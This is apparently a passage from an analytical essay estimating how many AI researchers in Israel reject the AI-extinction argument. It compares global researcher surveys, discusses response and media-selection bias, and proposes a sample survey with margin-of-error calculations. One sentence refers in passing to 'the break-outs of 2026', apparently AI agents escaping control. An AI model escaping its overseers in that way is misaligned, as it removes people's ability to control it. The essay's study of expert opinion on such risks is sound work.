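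The actual counts are smaller. Among academics working in Israel, Haddad has plainly rejected the extinction argument, and Goldberg has ranked rogue AI below a more immediate danger. Shashua has made no clear statement about extinction. The three signatories are on the other side. With two skeptics and three worried researchers out of 100, the share of skeptics could be anywhere from 2% to 97%, because the views of the other 95 are unknown.

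Even this range assumes that all five belong to Shoham's hundred, and leaving any of them out would widen it. Some may not belong, because Dori has retired and the Center for AI Safety lists the signatories under "AI Scientists", a broader label than "core AI".

The range spans 95 percentage points because the positions of 95 of the 100 researchers are unknown. Each additional researcher who states a position narrows the range by one point, so if 20 more did, it would still span 75 points.

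Two of the five researchers (40%) are skeptics, but the share in the whole field may be different because people who speak up may differ from those who don't. If worried researchers are three times as likely as skeptics to make their opinions public, about 67% of the field would be skeptical. If skeptics are three times as likely to do so, the figure drops to 18%. Five people would be too few for a good estimate even if they were a fair sample.

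### What AI researchers elsewhere think

The most widely used figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question was how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version of the question. The median estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean.

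The question is broader than the extinction argument because it includes "disempowerment". Median answers to other versions of the question were 5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues also report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Shalev-Shwartz may have been right that most researchers weren't scared, but many of them evidently didn't think the danger was negligible.

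In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed researchers who had written AI papers in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Existential risk was the main worry in 3.4% of these answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for the effect on jobs.

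O'Donovan and colleagues use the low figure to counter the attention that extinction receives. The figure is low partly because they counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%. Adding that category and general worries about advanced AI, safety and disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%, which is still a small minority but more than three times the original figure.

The 2023 survey measured how likely researchers think extinction is, and the 2024 survey measured what they worry about most, so the results are easier to reconcile than the organizers' criticisms of each other suggest. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe and is nearly certain that fraud will increase may well name fraud as the main worry, which would fit the typical answer in both surveys.

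### Who answered, and who refused

Only a small share of the people invited to either survey responded. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace puts the response rate at 15% for the 2023 survey and 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, give its rate as 7.6%. Their figure counts the 7,595 people who began the questionnaire, out of 99,516 invited, while Grace's counts only the 4,260 whose responses were included in the final analysis.

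Some researchers refuse to take surveys because they dislike the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of the questions took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". When skeptics decline for this reason, the results overstate how worried the field is.

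Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that people like Dietterich might make up 10% of those who didn't respond, though she thinks that unlikely. Even if they did, the result would change little, provided the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered. About 17,200 of the 20,000 researchers she invited did not take part, so about 1,700 skeptics would be missing. If all of them had given very low probabilities, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers she received, instead of the 50th.

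A self-selected audience can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer among attendees of a Harvard event on the subject was in the 40–60% range beforehand, about ten times the researchers' figure for a similar question. The wording wasn't identical, and the surveys were more than two years apart, but people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are unlikely to be typical.

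The effect of familiarity with the arguments is less clear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. If many Israeli researchers have never read the arguments, they may be unconcerned without having rejected them. But AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The correlation in the 2025 study could also arise because worried people have more reason to read about safety.

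### From the world to Israel

The published summaries of these surveys give no separate result for Israel. AI Impacts compared respondents by the region where they took their first degree, including the United States, Europe and Asia, and by whether they worked in universities or industry. Each group gave a median of at least 5%. In the London survey, the 3,765 people who named a country of work were spread across 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China.

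A breakdown for Israel would include very few people. If, for illustration, Israelis made up 1% of the 2023 respondents, only about 13 would have answered the main extinction question.

The best available guess is that Israeli researchers hold views similar to those of the colleagues they meet at conferences. If so, a typical one would put the chance of catastrophe at around 5% and worry more about something else. Haddad, who says flatly that AI won't destroy humanity, would be more confident than the typical researcher, while Goldberg, who worries more about bad advice than rogue AI, would be close to the norm. The guess could be wrong if researchers in Israel's small academic community, which has close ties to industry, have formed different views.

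Both surveys are also old and predate the long-running agents and the break-outs of 2026. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for human researchers. It put the same question to 241 language models, whose answers don't show what professors now think.

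### Who gets interviewed

Reporters usually ask researchers about extinction while covering other news. AI21 had launched a product a week before Shoham's interview with Globes, and Haddad spoke a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became public. Globes also interviewed Eran Toch, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, about Sutskever's start-up, according to the university's *Interview about Superintelligence and OpenAI's ex chief scientist*. Founders have more such occasions than other researchers, and they have products and funding rounds to promote.

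Of the five people in Israel who have expressed some form of skepticism since 2017, three founded companies: Shashua, Shalev-Shwartz and Shoham. The other two are Goldberg and Haddad. Founders surely make up a smaller share of the field, though there is no exact figure. This imbalance may affect the opinions that reach the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about the risks of AI.

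All five are men, but this is only weak evidence of bias. In the London survey, 81% of respondents described themselves as male. If Israel's field has the same proportion, a random group of five would be all male about 35% of the time. The group does look senior, since all five are professors or heads of companies or programs, and a doctoral student's doubts would rarely make the news. The signatories, however, include an assistant professor.

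Researchers who say nothing about it may think the extinction argument is absurd, may agree with it but fear looking foolish, or may never have considered it. Many have probably never been asked. Before Goldberg's 2025 post about rogue AI, for example, others could only have guessed his position.

### A survey that would settle the question

Because the field is so small, a survey could find the answer cheaply. Suppose that organizers draw a random sample of *n* people from a field of *N*, and a share *p* of them are skeptics. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is about

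1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)).

The last factor reduces the margin when the sample covers much of the field. If 60 people out of 100 are sampled and opinion is evenly divided, the margin is about 8 percentage points, compared with almost 13 if the 60 came from a very large population.

The table applies the same calculation to each definition of the field and shows how little the known opinions, from two skeptics and three worried researchers, reveal in each case.

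| Definition of the field | Researchers | Possible share of skeptics now | Sample for an 8-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and data science faculty | 70 | 3–96% | 48 |
| Core AI academics | 100 | 2–97% | 60 |
| AI, data science and robotics | 270 | 1–99% | 97 |
| Data science at seven universities | 400 | 0.5–99% | 110 |

A much larger field would need only a slightly larger sample. About 145 people would be enough for the 4,100 with advanced degrees in the old company survey. Drawing up a list of the whole group would be harder than questioning the sample.

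The 8-point margin holds only if all 60 people drawn at random answer. If the organizers instead write to all 100 and 60 choose to reply, half of them skeptics, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, because nobody knows what the other 40 think. At the 2023 survey's response rate, only 15 of the 100 would reply. The organizers should therefore concentrate on getting the randomly chosen 60 to answer, using phone calls and payment. AI Impacts paid its respondents $50 each, which would come to $3,000 here.

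The organizers should not be an AI safety group, a company or the ministry that funds the field. They should offer the questionnaire in Hebrew and English. The invitation should describe its subject only as the future of AI. To meet Dietterich's objection, half the participants could answer questions about everyday harms before any mention of extinction. Protecting anonymity would need special care, because rank, university and specialty are often enough to identify someone in a field of 100.

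The main questions should separate three things that public statements tend to run together.

1. *Probability.* How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power? The 2023 wording would allow a comparison with other countries, and a follow-up should ask about everyone dying after people lose control of AI.
2. *Timing.* By what year is there an even chance of AGI, and how likely is extinction by 2035, 2050 and 2100?
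3. *Priority.* How would you divide 100 points of government spending on AI risks among extinction, crime, misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs?

A researcher could, without contradiction, put the chance of extinction at 1%, expect AGI in 2060 and still give extinction 40 of the 100 points because so many lives are at stake. Another could put the chance at 10%, expect AGI in 2035 and give extinction no points because they believe no government program would help. Asking researchers only whether they were worried would not reveal either combination of answers.

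It would also help to ask participants whether they have ever spoken publicly about extinction and whether a reporter has ever invited them to. Their answers could show whether the imbalance arises because skeptics accept more invitations than worried researchers who are invited equally often, or because reporters mostly call founders.
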